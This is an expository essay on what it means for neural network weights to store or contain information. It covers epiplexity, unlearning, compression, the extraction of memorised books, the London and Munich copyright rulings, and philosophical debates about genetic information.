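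Shannon's theory gives an even smaller number. With a fixed seed, only one set of weights is possible, so the entropy is zero. With a random 64-bit seed, the entropy is at most 64 bits, and those bits describe the seed rather than chess. Taken literally, the method of Morris and colleagues has the same problem. The training data are games that the program played against itself, so someone with the program and the seed could reproduce them all without the weights, and having the weights would not shorten the description of the games. The method of Achille and colleagues would give a large number with an ordinary Gaussian code, but a tiny one with a code that assigns short descriptions to the output of short programs.

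Epiplexity avoids this result by limiting computation time. Let X be a collection of chess positions with a strong move for each, and let the time limit T allow a moment's computation per position. A program that contained only the rules and the training procedure would exceed the limit, because it would have to repeat thousands of hours of computation before its first prediction. A program that predicts well within the limit has to contain the results of such computation in some form, for example what the pieces are worth or which openings are sound, so on this account the computation produced the information.

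If T is large enough, this information disappears again. In principle, a short program can play chess perfectly by following every line of play to its end and choosing the best, a method known as minimax. The best strategy would contain very little information for an observer able to run this program, but it may contain a lot for anyone else.

The argument about AlphaZero is qualitative, but Finzi and colleagues measured the same effect in a simpler system. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the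 data was effectively random for them. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the models got more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

In another experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out intermediate rows before the final one. With enough computing power, these models gave a shorter total description than those that predicted the final row directly, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. Models that could not do this had to learn a larger collection of approximate regularities, like a chess player who cannot calculate to the end of the game.

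Everything in AlphaZero's weights follows from the rules and the training procedure, just as everything in a printed table of logarithms follows from the definition of a logarithm. People still used such tables for centuries because looking up a number was much faster than calculating it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity takes that difference into account. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of their size, a much weaker general result than the AlphaZero example suggests. The size of AlphaZero's network also does not establish how much structure chess contains for a player with limited time, since a much smaller program might play as well.

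## Comparing weights with digital files

By the estimate for a model with 8 billion weights, a novel would take up about one part in 60,000 of the space. The novel would therefore fit, but this doesn't show that the weights can hold it the way a hard disk does. Words such as "store", "contain" and "copy" suggest that they can, because most people learned to apply these words to digital things by using files.

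### What a file does

When someone saves a novel on a laptop, a published standard determines how bits represent characters. In UTF-8, the usual standard for text, 01000001 is a capital A on every computer and in every document. Opening the file gives back exactly the characters that were saved. The file has an address, so the laptop can find the novel, or its last page, without reading anything else. Deleting the novel leaves every other file unchanged.

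Many digital stores lack one of these properties. JPEG compression permanently discards some of a photograph's detail. Many archives compress a whole folder into one continuous stream, so removing a document from the middle requires unpacking and rewriting the stream. Part of the decoder for an encrypted disk is secret. All of these stores still hold data, so weights that lack one of the properties may still store data. But every store needs some decoder that can recover its data.

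A file of weights stores numbers in the same sense that any other digital file stores data. In one common format, the file begins with a list of the name, size and position of each of the network's matrices, followed by the numbers themselves. Any program that follows the standard can read any weight exactly, or remove one matrix without changing the other numbers. People disagree about whether such a file also encodes other things, such as facts or books.

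That takes a further decoder, which consists of the program that runs the network and a rule for choosing each next token. This decoder is also public for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. But the program needs a prompt as well as the weights, and it returns a continuation of that prompt. No standard program takes the weights alone and lists what the model was trained on.

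Finding a special decoder that turns the weights into a text doesn't by itself show that the weights hold the text, because such a decoder can be built for any file that is long enough. For example, one can compare a novel bit by bit with an equally long stretch of the weights file, recording 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Flipping the bits marked 1 then turns the weights into the novel. The same method works with a large holiday photograph instead of the weights. The record is as long as the novel, so using the weights saves no space. Unrestricted alignment maps could match a network to an algorithm it didn't implement for much the same reason. A decoder is evidence that a file holds a text only if the decoder is much shorter than the text, or if someone chose the decoder without knowing the text.

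### Changing or deleting one item

Nobody has found a table that lists where each fact is in a language model, but researchers have changed single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adjusted one matrix in a middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded. This closely resembles rewriting a record, except that the edits worked in only one direction. Sentences that run from the landmark to the city needed a separate edit from those that run from the city to the landmark. Locating a fact also helps less than locating a file, whose address is also the place to write to. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the test Meng and colleagues had used to locate a fact gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit.

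Editing one item tends to change others because many items share the same weights. For example, a store might have two weights, w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 10. Two numbers identify each question. To answer, the store multiplies the first number by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the products.

| Question | Identifying numbers | Answer | Answer after setting w₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 5 | 0 |
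| B | 0, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.6, 0.8 | 11 | 8 |

Setting w₁ to 0 deletes the answer to A and leaves the answer to B unchanged, but it also spoils the answer to C. No edit can change the answer to A while preserving the other two, because the answers to B and C together determine both weights. A real layer has millions of weights, but those weights are also used to answer a very large number of questions. Adding new facts can also damage earlier ones, as it did in the models of O'Neill and colleagues, whereas saving a new document does not harm an old one.

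The sure way to delete a training item from a network is to train again from the start without it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate network on each and combining their outputs. Each item then has, in effect, a rough address, because deleting it requires retraining only the network that was trained on it.

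To make a model trained in the ordinary way stop producing an item, researchers adjust its weights, which is known as unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, made a Llama 2 model behave as if it hardly knew the novels. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, could still reliably extract some of that knowledge. Saving a document at lower quality never restores a deleted paragraph, but rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that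 rounding often produced the same values as it would have without unlearning.

### Prediction as compression

Weights are more like compressed files than ordinary ones, since any model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding does this by turning a text into a single number between 0 and 1. At each step, it divides the current interval among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then keeps the share belonging to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives the three tokens in "The cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

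| Token | Probability | Interval so far |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.1875 |

Every binary fraction that starts with 0.0010 lies in the last interval, so the sender only needs to send the digits 0010. The receiver needs the same model to decode them, by finding that the number falls in the share of "The", then of "cat", then of "sat". The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 1/16, so the code takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Longer texts work the same way, with an overhead of a bit or two for the whole text. A model that predicts the text better produces a wider final interval and therefore a shorter code.

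Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress data. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program. It also compressed fragments of photographs to less than half their size, while the image format PNG reduced them to 58.5%. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so its weights can hardly have contained the photographs, and the saving must have come from general skill at prediction.

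These percentages leave out the size of the decoder. To recover the gigabyte of Wikipedia, the receiver needs Chinchilla's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Including them brings the compressed size to about 14,000% of the original. A small transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed the same text to 17.0% without its weights and 17.7% with them, so it was by far the better choice for that one gigabyte. But if Chinchilla were used to compress the several terabytes of text it trained on, its weights would add only 2 or 3 percentage points.

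Earlier that year the writer Ted Chiang had made the comparison with compression famous in a *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. Chiang began with a photocopier that had altered a house plan in 2013. To save memory, the machine stored similar-looking patches only once, and three rooms of different sizes all came out labelled 14.13 square metres. The error was hard to notice because the numbers were legible. Chiang suggested that a chatbot's false statements arise in a similar way, when a model that has kept only an approximation of the web fills the gaps with something plausible.

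The JPEG comparison is right about size, since the weights are much too small to hold a complete copy of the training text, and it explains why an invented detail can look as sharp as a true one. But it leaves out what a model gains by generalising. Chiang notes that a program that had learned the rules of arithmetic could discard a long list of sums and regenerate it without loss, and he takes the mistakes that models then made on large sums as a sign that they had not learned the rules. Later models got much better at such sums, and to that extent "blurry" is the wrong word. The comparison also suggests that the blur is fairly even, as it is across a JPEG, but with books it is very uneven.

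### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used in training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest themselves, including famous novels, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

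They took a passage of 100 tokens from the start of a book, moved ten characters forward, took another, and went on to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. For each passage they asked how likely the model was, given the first 50 tokens, to continue with exactly the next 50. This doesn't require generating anything. One run of the model over the passage gives the probability of each token after the ones before it, and the probability of the whole continuation is the product

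p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reach only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Arithmetic coding needs about 10 bits to encode a continuation with a probability of 0.1%, compared with 185 bits for 50 tokens of text at the well-compressed rate of 3.7 bits per token.

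A strong predictor might conceivably reach the threshold on a book it had never seen. Cooper and colleagues checked this with novels published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 had finished training. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so even the most predictable would take about 50 bits to encode. They also tested Phi-4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could reproduce from one Books3 title were quotations found all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

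The results varied greatly. The table gives the share of each book's text that falls within at least one continuation whose probability exceeds the stated value. All three models were trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
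| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For most books, as for *Sandman Slim*, little of the text could be extracted from most models. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 are extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model holds practically all of Orwell's *1984*, so the average for a collection is a poor guide to any one book in it.

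Models of similar size also differed in how much of a book they retained. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8% and a DeepSeek model 3.9%. Newer Llama models usually retained more of a book than older ones of the same size. A book's popularity also seems to matter, probably because pieces of popular books appear all over the web. The passages that several companies' models had in common were often famous quotations.

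How much of a book researchers can extract from a model also depends on how they prompt it. With prompts of 50 tokens, the researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with prompts of 800 tokens, nearly 80%. For some other books, longer prompts hardly helped. A high extraction rate is therefore stronger evidence that a model contains a book than a low rate is that it doesn't.

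Reading out a book this way requires having the book, since the prompts come from it. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B starting with only the beginning of its first sentence, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method without randomness that keeps several likely continuations (here eight) and ends with the most probable. The model added 50 tokens at a time, using only the latest 3,000 as input, so before long its input was entirely its own output. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, where the code inserted the next chapter's heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

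### Where the text comes from

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the best-known argument that such a text is inside the model. Its definition of memorisation, written for lawyers, is that a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. This definition excludes some of the traces that a text leaves in the weights, such as those that let Morris and colleagues recognise training passages the model could not reproduce.

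Memorisation, as Cooper and Grimmelmann define it, is broader than extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output a copy of a text. Any way of reconstructing the text from the model counts. On their account, memorisation happens during training, and a later output only reveals it.

They argue by elimination. If a model outputs a long and distinctive text, chance cannot explain it. The program that runs the model is the same for every text, so it cannot be the source either. They conclude that the text must be in the weights because "There is nowhere else it could be", in a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote.

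The information in a model's output can also come from the prompt. When the *New York Times* showed in a lawsuit that ChatGPT could reproduce long stretches of its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model into doing so. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by arguing that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because measuring the distance from its tip to exactly the right point and converting the number into text would produce the day's lead article.

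In the joke, as in the bit-by-bit record, the instructions for where to look already contain the article, because picking out a point precisely enough to spell out an article takes about as many digits as the article itself. Counting bits shows whether the same is true of a prompt. "Mr. and Mrs. D" is six tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, or at most 102 bits. If the novel has around 100,000 tokens, it takes about 370,000 bits even when well compressed. The recovery code was about 100 lines long and, apart from the chapter headings and a few settings, would have been the same for any other book. So nearly all of the information came from the weights.

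Other prompts supply more information. If a model is given the first nine lines of a ten-line poem and produces the tenth, the result reveals little about its weights when the rhyme and sense make that line easy to guess. The 50-token prompts in the survey of books also supplied a lot of information, but the results for the novels from 2025 show that a prompt of that length is not enough for a model to reproduce text from a book it was not trained on.

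Another objection is that a file gives the same output every time, whereas a language model may answer the same prompt differently. In a talk reported by *AI Initiative Speaker Series*, Lemley said the model has probability pathways, in which each correct token makes the next one very likely, and contrasted these with a fixed copy such as a PDF. According to the newsletter Writers Bloc, earlier technologies that courts dealt with, from compiled code to video games, were all deterministic.

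Any randomness comes from the program that runs the model, not from the weights. For a given prompt, the weights yield the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny rounding effects. The program then either draws a token at random or uses a method without random draws, such as beam search. A random draw matters more when the probability is low. A continuation with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand tries. Whoever picks it out has to know what to look for and supplies about 10 bits by choosing it, so the model still supplies most of the 185 bits. If the probability were one in 10⁵⁶, picking out the right continuation would take about as many bits as writing down the passage in a good code, and the model would contribute nothing beyond what the code did.

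Both objections therefore depend on how many bits someone has to add from outside, either in the prompt or by choosing among outputs. This number varies smoothly, so any cut-off is a convention. Cooper and colleagues set theirs high enough to avoid false alarms, accepting that they miss some memorised text.

### Two courts on what a model stores

Within a week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether a model can contain a copy. The London case, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the weights would count as an infringing copy if the training had taken place in Britain. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability replied that the model contained no images, only learned parameters. According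 to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store the training images as such, and relied instead on the fact that the training had involved copying its pictures.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. In the passage Wiggin (2025) quotes, she accepts that exposure to the pictures alters the weights but holds that the finished model stores none of them. She describes the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". On this view, a history of copying is not enough, because the finished object must itself hold a copy. That is surely right about storage. For example, the average height of a million people depends on every measurement but does not contain any of them.

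The contrast between patterns and copies is less secure. *Privacy copyright and generative models* (Carlini, 2025) shows a picture from Stable Diffusion's training data next to the same picture as researchers extracted it from the model. Such extractions are rare. In the 2023 experiment behind this example, Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the captions of 350,000 images that occurred especially often in the training data and recovered about a hundred of the images. The judge's description probably fits almost all of the training images. But a pattern can be so specific that following it reproduces one particular picture, and then the model has both learned a pattern and kept a copy. Carlini did the research with privacy and security in mind and worries about its use in copyright cases, where lawyers on both sides cite his work.

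In the Munich case, GEMA, an organisation that manages music rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found a reproduction in the model itself as well as in the answers to users. PwC's *LG München* summarises the court's reasoning, which resembles the argument by elimination. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out a chance match because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters in a form from which they could be reproduced. The conclusion did not change because the parameters hold only probability values or because users had entered simple prompts. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, notes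 that in the court's view such prompts do not shift responsibility for the output to the user.

The Munich court thus counts a work as stored if it can be recovered, whatever the format. It took the same view in a case against the music generator Suno, which Rath (2026) reported on in *Klage der Gema* at the end of July. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court likened the model to a JPEG or an MP3, formats that lose some detail but still hold the picture or the song. The comparison works better here than in Chiang's essay because the court applied it to six particular compositions, and one can check whether the model outputs a slightly degraded version of a single work.

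Some of the disagreement between the courts comes from the evidence. The Munich court had outputs to compare with the lyrics, while Getty's argument would have made Stable Diffusion a copy of every picture used in training, whether or not anyone could recover it. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI's model could contain nine lyrics even if nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion contained Getty's photographs. But the London judge's general description of the weights as mere patterns, offered as a reason why they hold no copy, conflicts with the Munich court's view that the format is irrelevant.

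Neither ruling was final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal in London was due to hear Getty's appeal that month.

### Containing a text and giving it up easily

American courts had not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law they will most likely apply a functional test, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Under this test, a language model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work in outputs. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits, though not at the time of writing the article.) Llama 3.1 70B would presumably count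 as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, since six tokens and some standard code are enough to extract it. The result for *Beloved* is less clear, because most of the book appears only if the user types in long extracts.

The functional test is close to a measure of usable information, with an ordinary user as the reader. Under both, what a model "contains" can change while its weights stay the same. If a company adds a filter that blocks known lyrics, its users can no longer extract them, although Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that such safeguards belong to the system around the model and leave the memorised text in place. A better search method lets users extract more. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which a deterministic method often produced, nearly word for word and on the first attempt, passages that random sampling would have yielded about once in a thousand tries.

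That may be acceptable for a court, because copyright is largely about what people can do with a thing. But a description of the network needs to separate how much information someone must add to get the text out from how hard that information is to find. Decrypting a novel may take only a 256-bit key, but finding the key is practically impossible for anyone who doesn't already have it.

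## What genetic information means in biology

DNA is the most familiar thing, besides digital files, that people describe as storing information. Biologists speak of transcription, translation, editing and proofreading. They say that genes encode proteins, which is fairly uncontroversial. Some also say that genes encode traits such as altruism, and philosophers and biologists have argued about that claim for decades.

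### Three bases for one amino acid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends largely on their order. In the early twentieth century nobody knew how cells get this order right. Enzymes might have arranged the amino acids, but enzymes are themselves proteins, so something would have had to arrange their amino acids too.

DNA carries genetic information in a chain of four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into a similar molecule, messenger RNA. A structure called a ribosome then moves along the RNA three bases at a time. Small adaptor molecules, tRNAs, match a triplet of bases at one end and carry an amino acid at the other, and the ribosome joins these amino acids into a chain. The genetic code is the table that pairs triplets with amino acids. For example, CCC specifies proline and CAC specifies histidine. Of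 the 64 triplets, 61 specify one of twenty amino acids and the other three end the chain.

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, explains why "code" is a reasonable word for this. The template and the product are different kinds of molecule, so a rule has to connect them. Each triplet specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are, so we can work out a long chain one triplet at a time. The rule also seems largely arbitrary, since nothing in the chemistry of proline requires CCC. The pairing depends on the tRNAs and the enzymes that load them. The biologist John Maynard Smith (2000), in *The Concept of Information in Biology*, notes that mutations can change the pairing, with lethal results.

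Arbitrariness is the most disputed of these features. Some pairings probably go back to chemical attractions between amino acids and ancestral RNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any cause looks arbitrarily related to its effect if one ignores enough of the steps between them. A few critics also object that the DNA alone does not predict the protein, because animal and plant cells often cut and edit the RNA before using it. But most philosophers accept talk of coding at this level, including Paul Griffiths, a leading critic of informational language elsewhere in biology.

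### From proteins to traits

The claim that genes code for traits goes much further. Godfrey-Smith discusses a passage in which Frank Sulloway reports a belief that genes for altruism exist, because related traits such as empathy are moderately heritable. If research had instead linked cooperation to certain surroundings, nobody would have said that those surroundings code for cooperation. So "coding for" a trait must mean more than helping to cause it.

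Godfrey-Smith holds that genes code for the order of amino acids and nothing else, not even the folded shape of the protein. The effects of a message are not all part of its content. If you order an extra-large pizza knowing that this will make the delivery late, you have not ordered a late delivery. In *What is Biological Information?*, from the interview programme Closer To Truth, Griffiths compares the genetic code to naval flag signals. Someone limited to signals such as "weigh anchor now" cannot write a novel, and the genetic code similarly cannot express "grow a leg".

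Godfrey-Smith supports this limit with a thought experiment, based on an idea scientists once took seriously, in which genes are proteins that serve as templates for themselves. Twenty kinds of connector molecule would each attach to one kind of amino acid in the old chain and hold another of the same kind in place for the new one. A cell would then contain a sample of each protein it needs, and there would be no genetic code. Yet once a protein was finished, development, inheritance and evolution could continue almost as they do now. If removing the code changes so little, the code cannot be what gives genes their influence over whole organisms.

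Maynard Smith agrees that such a world would lack a code, but thinks the difference between genetic and environmental causes would matter there just as much. If he is right, the claim that genes carry information about traits has to rest on something other than the code.

### The parity argument

The obvious alternative is Shannon's correlational sense of information. Griffiths and Russell Gray argued in 1994 that it gives genes no special place, and Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, develops the point. The argument runs as follows:

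1. In Shannon's sense, one thing carries information about another if their states are correlated.
2. Genes carry information about traits in this sense. Someone with the gene for achondroplasia, for example, will have short arms and legs.
3. Other factors do so too. A malnourished baby will be underweight, and the temperature of a crocodile's nest determines the sex of the young.
4. Shannon's theory does not determine which of these factors is the source of the message and which are only conditions under which it travels.
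5. So Shannon information gives genes no special role in development.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Viewers normally treat the broadcast as the source and the state of the aerial and the television as channel conditions. Engineers used to reverse these roles by broadcasting a test card, a fixed picture, and using the distortions in it to learn about the equipment. Similarly, differences between organisms give us information about their genes if we hold the surroundings constant, and about their surroundings if we hold the genes constant.

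Maynard Smith accepts the argument for Shannon information. But the argument doesn't show that all factors carry the same amount of it. He and Eörs Szathmáry had pointed out that DNA and human language can form an unlimited number of different sequences, whereas most other inherited factors have only a few states. Griffiths replies that this comparison counts every outcome that genes could produce as the rest of the system varies, but only those that the other factors could produce with one fixed genome. His objection makes any exact ranking doubtful, though it is still hard to imagine a fair count in which nest temperature carries nearly as much information as a genome.

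Mutual information is symmetric, so it also cannot capture the direction from genes to their products. Suppose all 64 triplets are equally likely, so that a triplet has an entropy of 6 bits. Different triplets can specify the same amino acid, so the outcome (an amino acid or "stop") has an entropy of only about 4.22 bits. Knowing the triplet removes all of that uncertainty. Knowing the outcome removes the same amount of uncertainty about the triplet, reducing it from 6 bits to about 1.78. The same symmetry holds for traits, so someone who learns that a person is male can predict a Y chromosome.

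Some of the information in DNA is like the information in tree rings, which scientists use but the tree does not. Mitochondrial DNA is more diverse in African populations than in others, and researchers have taken this as a sign that humans spread from Africa fairly recently. The pattern appears only when researchers compare many people, so no cell can respond to it. Genetic information can explain how an egg develops only if it has an effect within the organism.

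### Information from natural selection

People usually mean more by genetic information than Shannon's theory covers. Stegmann (2009), in *DNA, Inference, and Information*, lists four features of the ordinary notion. The information has content that an organism can fail to carry out, it belongs only or almost only to genes, it runs from genes to their products and not back, and it helps cause development. The drug thalidomide shows why the first feature matters. Children exposed to it in the womb had normal genes for limbs, and biologists want to say that their development failed to follow the genetic message. In Shannon's sense there was no failure, because those genes were correlated with stunted limbs when thalidomide was present.

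Maynard Smith tries to supply the missing features through natural selection, in line with teleosemantics, which explains content by a history of selection. A DNA molecule has its sequence because of the protein it specifies, "but a cloud is not black because it predicts rain". He compares this to evolving a program for Fox and Geese, a board game in which four pieces try to corner a fifth. Strings of bits set the program's strategy, and the programmer keeps the strings that play best, copies them with random changes and repeats. Nobody could tell from the final string and its moves whether a person had designed it or selection had produced it, so Maynard Smith sees no reason to call only the designed string information.

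The same reasoning applies to genes that control other genes. Researchers put the mouse version of a gene called *eyeless* into fruit flies and activated it in a developing leg, where a fly's eye grew. Maynard Smith describes the gene as sending the signal "make an eye here". The signal works because the genes for building an eye have evolved sequences that respond to it. An enzyme that digests sugar has no such receiver, so it carries no information in this sense.

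Griffiths replies that selection has also shaped much that is not DNA. Methyl groups are small chemical tags that block the genes they cover. Cells copy the pattern of tags when they divide, and parents can pass some of it on to offspring. Some parasitic finches learn as chicks to recognise the species that raised them, and later lay their eggs in that species' nests. Queens of one species of fire ant start colonies with the same social structure as the one they grew up in. Experimenters who moved eggs between colonies found that this depends on the colony where the queen was raised, not on her genes. If a history of selection gives genes content, it gives these mechanisms content as well.

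Maynard Smith also appeals to the arbitrary link between a gene and its effects, but such arbitrariness is not unique to genes either. Stegmann gives the example of the water plant *Proserpinaca palustris*, which grows thread-like leaves when the days are short and undivided ones when the days are long and the shoot is above water. Under different selection pressures, the plant could have evolved the opposite response, so the link between day length and leaf shape is as arbitrary as the link between a gene and its effects.

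Even for DNA, a history of selection does not explain how the code works. Griffiths points out that CCC specifies proline even in a useless stretch of DNA with no history of selection, and would still do so if an engineer had inserted it believing that it specified leucine. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, add that two physically identical genes could have different contents because of their histories and yet affect development in the same way. Content that depends on a gene's history may explain why the gene is there, but it plays no part in the organism's development.

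Nicholas Shea's more detailed version follows Millikan in requiring a producer and a consumer of genetic messages. The producer is natural selection, which filters the genes of a population, and the consumer is the organism's whole system of development. In dry parts of Australia, for example, selection has favoured genes for leaves that lose little water. On this view, the genes carry both an instruction to grow such leaves and the information that conditions will be dry. Shea also has an answer to parity. Genes, and probably some chemical marks on them, evolved to make offspring resemble their parents, unlike a seabird's burrow, which keeps its chick at a steady temperature but did not evolve for that purpose.

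The weak point is the consumer, the mechanism that uses the information. Ribosomes and tRNAs are identifiable parts of a cell that use sequences to make proteins, but no part of an embryo uses a message about the shape of a whole limb, and nothing checks that the left legs match the right ones. Godfrey-Smith has asked whether there is any reason to believe in whole-organism consumers apart from the wish to give genes a richer content. Shea replies that organisms also rely on information from their surroundings, and that development reads the genome in much the same way. Shea also argues that in some cases selection seems to have acted on differences in how much individuals rely on each source. This is a good reason to compare the two sources when explaining how organisms adapt, but it does not identify a mechanism that does the reading.

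### A channel between generations

Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall think philosophers have wrongly focused on how information gets from genes to traits, when "transmission" in biology usually means passing genes from parents to offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that DNA is extremely well suited to this kind of transmission because it can hold any sequence of bases at almost any length, takes up little space, stays stable and can be copied very accurately. Biologists can recognise such a channel without knowing what its messages mean, just as an engineer can study a telephone line without understanding the callers' language.

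By their definition, something conveys information if its function is to reduce a receiver's uncertainty through its sequence. This excludes nest temperature, which has no such function, but includes methyl tags. They accept that genes may not be the only carriers of information, but they still reject parity between genes and everything else.

They also reply to Godfrey-Smith's example of a world with protein genes, where each amino acid could be copied only from another of its kind. A code can pair triplets with amino acids in different ways, and selection can favour the pairings that limit the damage from errors. For example, if a mutation changes the last base of CCC, the triplet still specifies proline. Many other mutations substitute an amino acid with similar chemistry. The code therefore affects the reliability of the whole system, an effect that Godfrey-Smith's argument left out.

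It is less clear what receives the message. An animal's egg has a complex structure before its own genes become active, so it can serve as a receiver. But most organisms are single cells that reproduce by dividing, and the daughter cell does not exist before the division. Godfrey-Smith later suggested treating the genome as a cell's memory, with no sender. Bergstrom and Rosvall could accept much of this, since they regard storing information and sending it as the same mathematical problem. But their account deliberately leaves out meaning, so it would still not show what genes specify about traits.

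### Instructions and fine control

Stegmann's own 2005 proposal treats DNA as a set of instructions for its immediate products. When a cell builds a strand of DNA or RNA, or a protein, the template determines which unit comes next. An instruction can have content even if it is carried out incorrectly. Stegmann compares this to a cake recipe. Even if most cooks got the recipe wrong, their usual result would not become the correct one. Unlike Maynard Smith's account, this one stays close to the chemistry and does not extend to instructions for whole limbs.

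But Godfrey-Smith doubts that calling a template a code tells us anything more once we know the chemistry by which it arranges amino acids, and the same doubt applies to calling it an instruction. Talk of rules and representations can summarise an unmanageable mass of physical detail in computers and brains, but in protein synthesis it describes events at the same level as the biochemistry. Stegmann's later historical study, *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, finds that the scientists who first promoted the word "code" in the 1950s used it for sketches of the molecular mechanism.

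Stotz and Griffiths accept that information may be a way of describing causes, and ask what is distinctive about the causes in question. They start from Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who in 1958 defined information as "the precise determination of sequence". To measure it, they ask how much control one variable gives over another. If C is the cause and E the effect, the specificity of C for E is

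I(Ĉ;E),

the mutual information between them when someone sets the value of C by intervention, which is what the hat over C means. This measure has a direction. Changing a triplet in the DNA can change the amino acid in the protein, but changing the amino acid leaves the DNA as it was.

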